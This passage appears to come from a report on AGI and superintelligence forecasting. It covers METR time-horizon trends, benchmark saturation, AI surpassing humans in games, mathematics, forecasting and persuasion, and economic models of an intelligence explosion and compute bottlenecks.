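METR has measured time horizons in other fields and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the growth rates really are similar, a field whose horizon is 100 times shorter is only 6.6 doublings behind, which is just over two years at the four-month rate and almost four years at the seven-month rate. This is a good reason to think the gap is small, but only where task length predicts difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time is a poor predictor of whether AI can answer questions about videos, and a 2026 study that found a similarly weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on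 predicting human times from AI performance, also describes METR's estimates for other fields as increasingly fragile when tasks are varied and open-ended.

In 2025 the case for a large gap often relied on things that AI couldn't do. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gave the example of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, which people could often solve in minutes and the best models almost never could. Sarma and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% on them by February 2026. Anyone who thinks the gap is small can fairly point out how quickly that example went out of date. But a computer can check the answer to a visual puzzle, so the result doesn't show that AI is getting better at work that is hard to check.

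Reliability is easier to quantify. For most models the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the two have grown at about the same rate. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would take many more tasks to measure, but a logistic curve through Mythos's 50% and 80% horizons puts it at roughly 4 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a different curve, in which the chance of success halves each time a task gets longer by a fixed amount. That curve gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, but it also gives an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, which is longer than METR measured.

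The 99% horizon would have to double nearly seven times to go from 4 minutes to an eight-hour day. If it grows as fast as the other horizons, which METR thinks likely, that would take a little over two years at the faster rate and four at the slower one. Many jobs don't need 99% reliability, especially if mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, but others, such as approving payments, may need more.

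METR's tasks are also much tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored them for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the task. According to Second Thoughts, the average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the tidier ones. This supports the view that AI will eventually be able to do messy work, only later than tidy work, but the support is limited because even the messier tasks in the set are tidy compared with office work.

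The people METR timed were also new to each job. When outside contractors fixed problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI's success rate matched what the contractors' times would predict. A 16-hour horizon may therefore correspond to work that an experienced insider finishes in one to three hours.

In November 2026 METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One task was to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are the most direct signs so far that AI's judgment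 lags behind its programming ability. They show AI's current level but not how fast it is improving.

Naam reports, using figures from inside OpenAI, that between June and October 2026 the 80% horizon on the company's own research tasks grew much more slowly than in METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario. If that continues, the gap between benchmarks and real work will widen, and adding a fixed delay to the benchmark trend will give dates that are too early. But the figures cover only four months at one company, and staff may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

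Time horizons don't account for cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows up to 5 times the cost of human labour, so if a person charged $100 an hour, an AI could spend $8,000 on a 16-hour task. That could pay for many failed attempts, but someone would also have to find out which attempts failed. Some of the recent improvement may have come from spending more on each task. Epoch notes that companies began using much more compute to run their models around the time reasoning models appeared, so it can't fully separate the effects of the two.

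The trend also depends on inputs that may not keep growing. The largest technology companies invested more than $300 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, which Sarma and colleagues treat as an implicit forecast of very capable AI. But Sarma and colleagues warn that these companies make some of the boldest predictions, and may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind a rival. Good public text for training could run out between 2026 and 2032, although AI-generated text may replace some of it. Kwa and colleagues expect slower growth in compute to slow the trend, and AI's help with AI research to speed it up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident there would be none.

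### Evidence from workplaces

If AI were close to doing most jobs, its effects might already be visible in workplaces. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but firms have been much slower to reorganise their work around AI. Sarma and colleagues cite research in Denmark that found AI had almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024. They also describe an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, where consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities but did substantially worse on tasks beyond them. In METR's trial, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, yet the programmers believed they had been 20% faster, so employees' own reports of how much AI helps them are poor evidence.

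All of these studies used models that are now well out of date. Firms also take years to reorganise around any new technology; electricity, for example, took decades to raise productivity measurably. People who think the gap is small add that AGI could do much of this reorganising itself, since it could learn a job as a new employee does. They argue that today's adoption figures can't show how quickly firms would reorganise with AGI's help.

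Slow adoption is weak evidence against early AGI if the forecast only requires AGI to exist, not to be widely used. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for example, requires a commercially available system but doesn't require any employer to have replaced staff with it. Slow adoption matters more for forecasts of unemployment or economic growth. It would also count against early AGI if firms were holding back because AI still can't do the work, but the studies don't distinguish that from ordinary inertia.

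### What AGI forecasting lacks

Sarma and colleagues say that, besides resolved forecasts, AGI forecasting still needs independent checks of the main models, benchmarks that last, and up-to-date information about what AI systems inside the companies can do.

Most of the influential models come from a single person or a small team. Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically tried to reproduce the compute forecasts, look for coding errors or test other assumptions, as modellers routinely do in climate science. The first published curve for AI 2027's time horizons contained an error, and METR corrected a statistical mistake in its own measurements in March 2026. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis is the kind of check that the RAND review recommends, and METR made it possible by publishing its data.

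Benchmarks lose their value quickly. The best score on the MMLU exam questions rose from 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023, close to the 90% that human experts get. Many later models have scored in the high 80s. Some high scores may also reflect memorization. When researchers removed one answer option from MMLU questions, GPT-4 filled in the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions were in its training data. AI companies' involvement in benchmarks raises further doubts. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but contributing mathematicians learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

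AI companies have the best information about how much AI contributes to AI research, and outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to release. Sarma and colleagues want regulators or independent evaluators to have regular access to this information. They also advise governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider. One trigger they suggest is an AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. At the four-month rate, that could happen in 2027, so a government that waits for the trigger before making plans might have very little time left.

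A longer-lasting benchmark would still be hard to use for measuring AI beyond human level. METR can time a task only if some people can finish it, so it can't assign a time to a problem that nobody has solved.

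## What happened after AI passed human level in single fields?

Nobody has yet seen how long it takes to get from AGI to ASI, but AI has already passed the best people at several individual tasks. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to champion, then kept improving at roughly the same pace. In mathematics, general-purpose AI went from the level of the best high-school students to open research problems in little more than a year. These cases are the closest thing to direct evidence on the time between AGI and ASI, but each covers only one field.

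### Board games, images and StarCraft

AI Impacts has estimated, for five fields, how long AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans.

| Field | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Years between | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | Rating rose from 2902 to 3558 by 2020 |
| Draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Researchers solved the game in 2007 |
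| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | A new version won 89 of 100 games against the old one |
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Slower improvement up to 2020 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (a strong professional) | About 20 | Not clearly better than the best people |

Chess has the most useful records because its players have Elo ratings. A player who is $d$ points ahead of an opponent can expect to score this share of the points, counting a draw as half:

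$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the crossing from a 1957 program rated about 800, a beginner's level, though that rating comes from an unsourced graph by Moravec. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore uses 2006 as the end date, because that year the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated a program called Rybka at 2902, above Kasparov's 2851. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, which implies an expected score of about 98% against the 2006 Rybka.

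Chess programs kept improving at a similar pace after they passed the best human players. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives a rating of 1631 for the best program on the Swedish list in 1984. The top rating then rose by an average of about 58 points a year until 2006, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. The list's ratings come mostly from games between programs, so they are only roughly comparable with human ratings.

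Chess is also one of the few fields where the AI Futures Project's definition of ASI (a lead over the best people that is twice their lead over the median professional) gives a numerical threshold. If a typical professional is rated 2500, the rating needed to become a grandmaster, Kasparov was 351 points ahead, and the threshold is 702 points above him, at 3553. The best program passed that between 2019 and July 2020, 13 or 14 years after programs overtook Kasparov. If a typical professional is rated 2200, a figure that AI Impacts quotes, the threshold is 4153, and no program had come close by 2020. Under either assumption, chess programs were better than every human for more than a decade without meeting this definition.

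Go programs improved much faster than chess programs after passing human level. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. That October, DeepMind revealed a version that had learned only by playing against itself and beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. This is a lead of about 360 Elo points, which would have taken chess programs nearly eight years to gain at their pace after 2006.

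DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, became superhuman at chess after only hours of self-play. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* doesn't accept this as evidence that the human range is narrow, because the first programs to play at a weak human level had appeared decades earlier. But it suggests that AlphaZero's rapid improvement may be more relevant to how quickly a very capable system would overtake the best people.

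According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the draughts program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994. Tinsley then withdrew because he had cancer, and Chinook took the title without ever having beaten him. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no program could get very far ahead of a player as good as Tinsley. AI Impacts knows of no similar limit in chess.

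The other two cases are weaker. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the beginners were five people with a median error rate of 19%. The expert was the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred images, and had an error rate of 5.1%. AI's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015, but a person who had trained for years might have done much better than the expert.

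*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) relies on a December 2018 match of StarCraft, a fast strategy game. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a professional who was about 13th in that year's championship standings. The AI compares less well with people if it can't give commands faster than human hands can.

None of these programs could do the research needed to build its own successor, so they aren't evidence of how short the AGI-to-ASI interval would be if AI were improving AI.

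### Mathematics

The AI systems that now do advanced mathematics are general-purpose language models. In July 2025, they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. That month, Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark, on which the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer be used to distinguish between the best models.

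FrontierMath problems have known answers, so solving all of them wouldn't show that AI can do anything new. Open problems are a better test, provided no one has already solved them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that GPT-5 had found existing solutions he hadn't known about. AI has since produced original proofs for some of the Erdős problems.

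OpenAI claimed a much bigger result in September 2026, when its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) said that an internal system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which had been open for roughly 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can ever break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the proof shows the equations can sometimes "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can break down.

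International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes how OpenAI did it:

1. Nearly 100 AI agents worked for about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations.
2. OpenAI then assigned about 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes, and they had a proof after 88 hours.
3. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

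A successful check in Lean leaves little room for a mistake in the reasoning, although people still have to confirm that the Lean version states the right problem. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported two weeks later that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but were struggling to learn anything from its 166 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted the result when OpenAI announced it, and OpenAI says it won't claim the money.

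The result is strong evidence that AI can do mathematics at the highest human level, but it's harder to say how far above that level it is. Mathematicians told NPR that people were already close to a solution, and OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that two researchers had solved a related problem. The attempt also used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. An agent-hour is not the same as an hour of a mathematician's time, but with that much work involved, it may be fairer to compare the AI with a whole research community than with its best member.

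Solving many open problems is better evidence of superhuman ability than solving one famous problem. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Todd says that AI had by then solved hundreds of other important open problems. No human mathematician solves hundreds of such problems in a few weeks. But many of the manuscripts have no Lean proof, and OpenAI says that those could contain errors. Mathematicians will need much longer to check the manuscripts and decide how many matter.

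### Are people already near the limit?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that most tasks aren't like chess. In many tasks, they say, people already perform close to the best achievable level because so much of the outcome is unpredictable. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

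The argument is easiest to see with forecasting. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's real chance is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the average score is

$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The first part does not depend on the forecaster's skill. For an event with a 30% chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 40% scores 0.22. If the best people are usually this close, even a perfect AI can improve on them very little.

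However, $q$ depends on what information is available. Someone who has read the early results of an election can forecast the outcome much more confidently than someone who hasn't. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes an AI that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and, another time, checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. AI can search this thoroughly for every question, which few people have time to do, so it may reach a lower limit than the human one.

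In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. AI improved faster than projected. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs finished second and fifth. The Forecasting Research Institute had already found in July that AI matched superforecasters on a different set of questions.

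These results don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor. If people are near the limit, AI should match them and then stop improving, so reaching parity is consistent with their view. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares the tournaments to exhibition matches. AI also seems weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Experts quoted in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought top superforecasters were still better at these. How soon ASI would follow AGI is also a conditional question.

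The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

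| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI's lead over them was still larger than their lead over random members of the public. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, didn't significantly improve their results.

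In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised 21.3 pence more per person, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity raised 6.6 pence more.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

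Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that giving a few pence to charity, or changing one's mind about a policy, isn't acting against one's own interests. They could add that their forecasting prediction allowed for teams of people with simple automated tools. Similar tools might have helped the debaters, who couldn't paste in prepared text.

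That supports the exact wording of the persuasion prediction, but not the general idea that people are near the limit of persuasion. If debaters had been close to the best possible performance, no AI could have beaten them by more than they beat the public. People are also limited by being unable to write 300 words in a second, which matters in any conversation by text.

They would probably also reply that tests like these don't measure practical usefulness. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) expect AI to reach top scores on existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at routine work through at least 2029, because rare errors are hard to remove. This forecast may be right, but it concerns how quickly AI becomes useful. AI could spread slowly through the economy even if human ability is nowhere near the limit.

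### Measuring AI above human level

Most tests of AI use answers supplied by people, which works badly once AI is as good as they are. A perfect score shows only that the test was too easy, and if AI disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, even though experts had written and checked them.

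Tests that measure tasks by how long they take people run into the same problem, as METR's did with tasks near 16 hours long. METR could add longer tasks, but someone would have to spend weeks doing each one to time it.

Harder exams remain useful for only a short time. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be hard for AI.

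Head-to-head ratings don't require an answer key. When chess programs play each other, the better one gains rating points even if no human understands its moves, because the rules determine who won. For most other work, a person has to judge. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and DeepSeek's had 1,424. Under the Elo formula, that gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. But they may simply like its style, and they can't reliably choose between two answers that are both beyond their understanding.

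Solving an open problem can show that AI has done something no person has done, if the solution is easier to check than to find. Mathematics fits this well, especially when proofs can be checked in Lean. But nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is until someone solves it, and some are open only because few people have tried them. A count of solved problems therefore can't show whether AI is slightly or vastly better than the best mathematicians.

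Real-world outcomes can be used to test AI in fields without proofs or rules. Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question in advance, so it can't be in the training data, and Metaculus can keep writing harder questions. But outcomes take time and depend partly on luck. Hindustan Times reports that a developer of one AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in the site's history, but with so many traders, some of the best results will be due to luck. His firm's AI didn't finish in the top five of the Metaculus Cup.

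For ASI, outcomes are probably the most useful of these measures because they cover the widest range of work. But some of the decisions that matter most, such as how to run a ministry, may take years to show results, and nobody can rerun them to see how well a person would have done.

### From one field to all fields

ASI has to beat people in nearly all fields, so its date depends on the fields where AI progresses most slowly. Suppose there are 20 fields, and AI has a 90% chance of greatly exceeding the best people in each of them by some year. If the fields are independent, the chance that it does so in all 20 is only 12%. If 18 out of 20 is enough, the chance is 68%. If one advance in general-purpose AI would bring success in every field, the chance is close to 90%, whether ASI requires all 20 fields or only 18.

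The older examples suggest that ability in one field is independent of ability in others. AlphaStar couldn't recognise a photograph, and AlphaGo couldn't play draughts. The recent examples suggest that abilities are more closely linked, since the same kind of language model now proves theorems, wins arguments and forecasts elections. In the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, an ordinary commercial model, and told it what strategy to use.

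A model can be far ahead of people in one field and far behind them in another. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* (2026) combines technical and scientific tests into one scale and estimates that leading models reached the level of an average person in late 2022 and of an expert in 2025. Yet MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) noted that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. If AI had been equally good at everything, it would have completed many more of them.

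AI has probably succeeded in mathematics partly because answers are easy to check. Forecasting has a similar advantage, because developers can test an AI on past events and correct its mistakes. AI's success in persuasion is harder to explain this way, because Hackenburg and colleagues used models that companies had trained for general use. A few more results like this, in fields where good work is hard to recognise, would be better evidence about ASI than another mathematics record.

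## Why might AGI lead quickly to superintelligence?

AI research is cognitive work, so AGI should be able to do it. If an AGI builds a better researcher than itself, and that one does the same, AI could get from AGI to ASI much faster than it got to AGI. The argument is old, but economists have only recently written it as equations and tried to estimate the numbers in them. The estimates so far are compatible with both an intelligence explosion and a burst of progress that fades.

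### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than they can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes the passage.

Good's ultraintelligent machine is already an ASI by most definitions, so his argument explains how an ASI could lead to something even more capable. It doesn't explain how AGI would lead to ASI. The philosopher David Chalmers filled that gap in *The Singularity* (2010) with three premises:

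1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI above human level soon after.
3. If there is AI above human level, there will be AI far above human level soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept all three premises and still expect a long interval between AGI and ASI. He also allowed that something could stop the process, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next machine.

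His case for the second premise is that people will probably create human-level AI by a method they can extend, for example by using a bigger computer or a better algorithm. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend that method to get a superintelligent child. The third premise relies on proportionality, the idea that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the 24th is about ten times as capable as the starting point. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation is more than about 21% more capable than the starting point.

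Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the question of speed as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of improvement}=\frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People supply most of the effort at first. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, AI supplies most of it, so the effort grows as AI improves. If recalcitrance then stays constant, progress is exponential. If recalcitrance falls, progress is faster than exponential, and if it rises quickly enough, progress slows even though AI is supplying most of the effort.

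Bostrom describes the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows as the design effort applied to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. This is true almost by definition, so it can't show whether AGI would lead to superintelligence quickly or slowly. Bostrom argued from examples that recalcitrance might be low, such as an AI that suddenly improves by reading everything on the internet. AI companies have already trained their models on much of that material.

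### The growth model

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces new technology, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to AI, it describes a software level $S$, usually a measure of how little computing power AI needs to reach a given ability. The growth rate of $S$ depends on research effort $R$:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}\propto R^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the return to effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if $\lambda$ is 1, but less than doubles it if $\lambda$ is lower, because some researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how fast ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, $S$ rises without raising $R$, so growth slows unless companies keep hiring.

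Once AI does the research, better software also means more research effort. Ord sets out the reasoning for efficiency. If software needs half as much computing power to do the same work, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ rises in proportion to $S$. The growth rate then depends only on the difference between the two exponents:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}\propto S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

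The table assumes that $\beta$ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of AI training. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| λ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.3 months | 2.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
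| 0.8 | 1.15 | 16 months | 7.6 years |

A fairly small change in $\lambda$ can determine whether a process keeps accelerating or keeps slowing. At $\lambda = 1.2$, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than three years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinitely many doublings to happen. Some limit would stop the acceleration first, but the equation could still describe a large part of the growth before then.

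Ord also shows that faster-than-exponential growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if the time needed to go once around the loop keeps shrinking towards zero. If each generation of AI takes three months to train and put to work, there can be only four generations a year, however large the improvement from one to the next. Growth could still be extremely fast, but it would remain finite at every date. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes this delay, and assumes that only part of each gain may survive testing, training and deployment.

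The table leaves out the jump in research effort when AI takes over the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large that jump could be in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day. That is enough to do the work of about 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's models.

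Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, the equation implies that a thousandfold increase in effort, equivalent to millions of researchers, would immediately make progress about 250 times as fast. That is implausibly high, probably because this version of the model ignores the chips those researchers would need for experiments.

A large jump could matter a great deal even without a feedback loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI systems doing research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. A summary of the paper says they expect a century's worth in a decade even if AI doesn't improve itself, growth in computing power stops and algorithms improve more slowly.

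### Estimates of the returns

Analysts usually report the ratio $r=\lambda/\beta$. Progress accelerates after full automation if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated $r$ from past progress in three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues give the 90% ranges as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, of which only the last is entirely above 1.

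Averaging across the three areas gives $\lambda=1.40$ and $\beta=1.01$. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before, and Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. Software efficiency would by then have doubled between eight and nine times, to roughly 360 times its starting level, so the result also depends on that much improvement being possible.

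A value of 1.40 for $\lambda$ is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists normally assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate work. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting published authors, which may have missed people in neighbouring fields. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the ratio $r$ is unchanged, $\beta$ is 0.72 and the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. That is still quick, but the conclusion is weaker if the estimate of $r$ is too high. With $\beta$ at 1 and $r$ at 1.1, the speedup takes about five years and requires software 10 billion times as efficient as today's.

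The estimates of $r$ may be too high. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have depended on bigger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the first stage of training became 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. If computing power stopped growing, $r$ could be lower. Chan and colleagues also list reasons it could be higher, including that most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training.

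Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, allowed for this uncertainty in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They varied $r$ from 0.4 to 3.6, along with the initial speedup and the distance to the limits of software. They put the chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60%, and the chance of compressing more than ten years at only about 20%. These estimates come from a model whose inputs are judgments about quantities that nobody has measured well.

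### Does scarce computing power stop the loop?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. In 2024, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Copying AI systems that do research can multiply the number of researchers within months, but chip factories take years to build. Whether a shortage of chips prevents an intelligence explosion depends on how well additional researchers can make up for limited experiments.

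Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Suppose research output depends equally on labour $R$ and computing power for experiments $E$:

$$\text{output}=\left(\tfrac12R^{\rho}+\tfrac12E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

If labour rises a thousandfold while $E$ stays the same, output rises about 330-fold when $\sigma$ is 2.6, about twofold when $\sigma$ is 0.5, and not at all when $\sigma$ is zero.

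In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated $\sigma$ by comparing how much labour and computing power OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used as relative prices changed from 2014 to 2024. Their basic version gave an elasticity of about 2.6, so labour could largely replace computing power. A second version, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, gave an elasticity close to zero.

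The second version would rule out an explosion driven by software alone. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many full-scale experiments, however many researchers it has. More efficient algorithms don't remove this limit by themselves, because they improve the experiments and the full-scale models by the same proportion.

The dispute is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and a better researcher might predict more. But some improvements work only at large scale, so a small test could miss them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the pair's findings inconclusive. It suggests that a company could settle the question by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing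 power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

### How the AI Futures Model gets to ASI

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 deals with scarce chips by separating two research skills, coding and "research taste". Taste is the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. The model has three stages:

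1. **Coding.** The model extends the trend in time horizons until AI can do all the coding at an AI company. The project calls this milestone the automated coder.
2. **Research taste.** AI's judgment improves until it matches the best human researchers. This brings the model to SAR, the superhuman AI researcher.
3. **Full automation.** AI does all the research, and the model follows its progress past SAR to TED-AI, the top-expert-dominating AI, and then to ASI.

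The supply of chips limits how much automating coding can speed up AI research, because even a company with unlimited programmers needs computing power to run experiments. Better research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments to run, can overcome part of that limit. If AI picks experiments that each yield three times as much progress, it can make the same progress with a third of the computing power.

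In the model's fastest runs, improving taste is enough to make each doubling shorter than the last, even without more chips. Better taste produces better AI, which has better taste. This works only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, which is another form of the comparison between $\lambda$ and $\beta$. In slower runs, this feedback loop dies out and AI needs more chips to reach ASI. The time from SAR to ASI can therefore range from months to many years in the same model.

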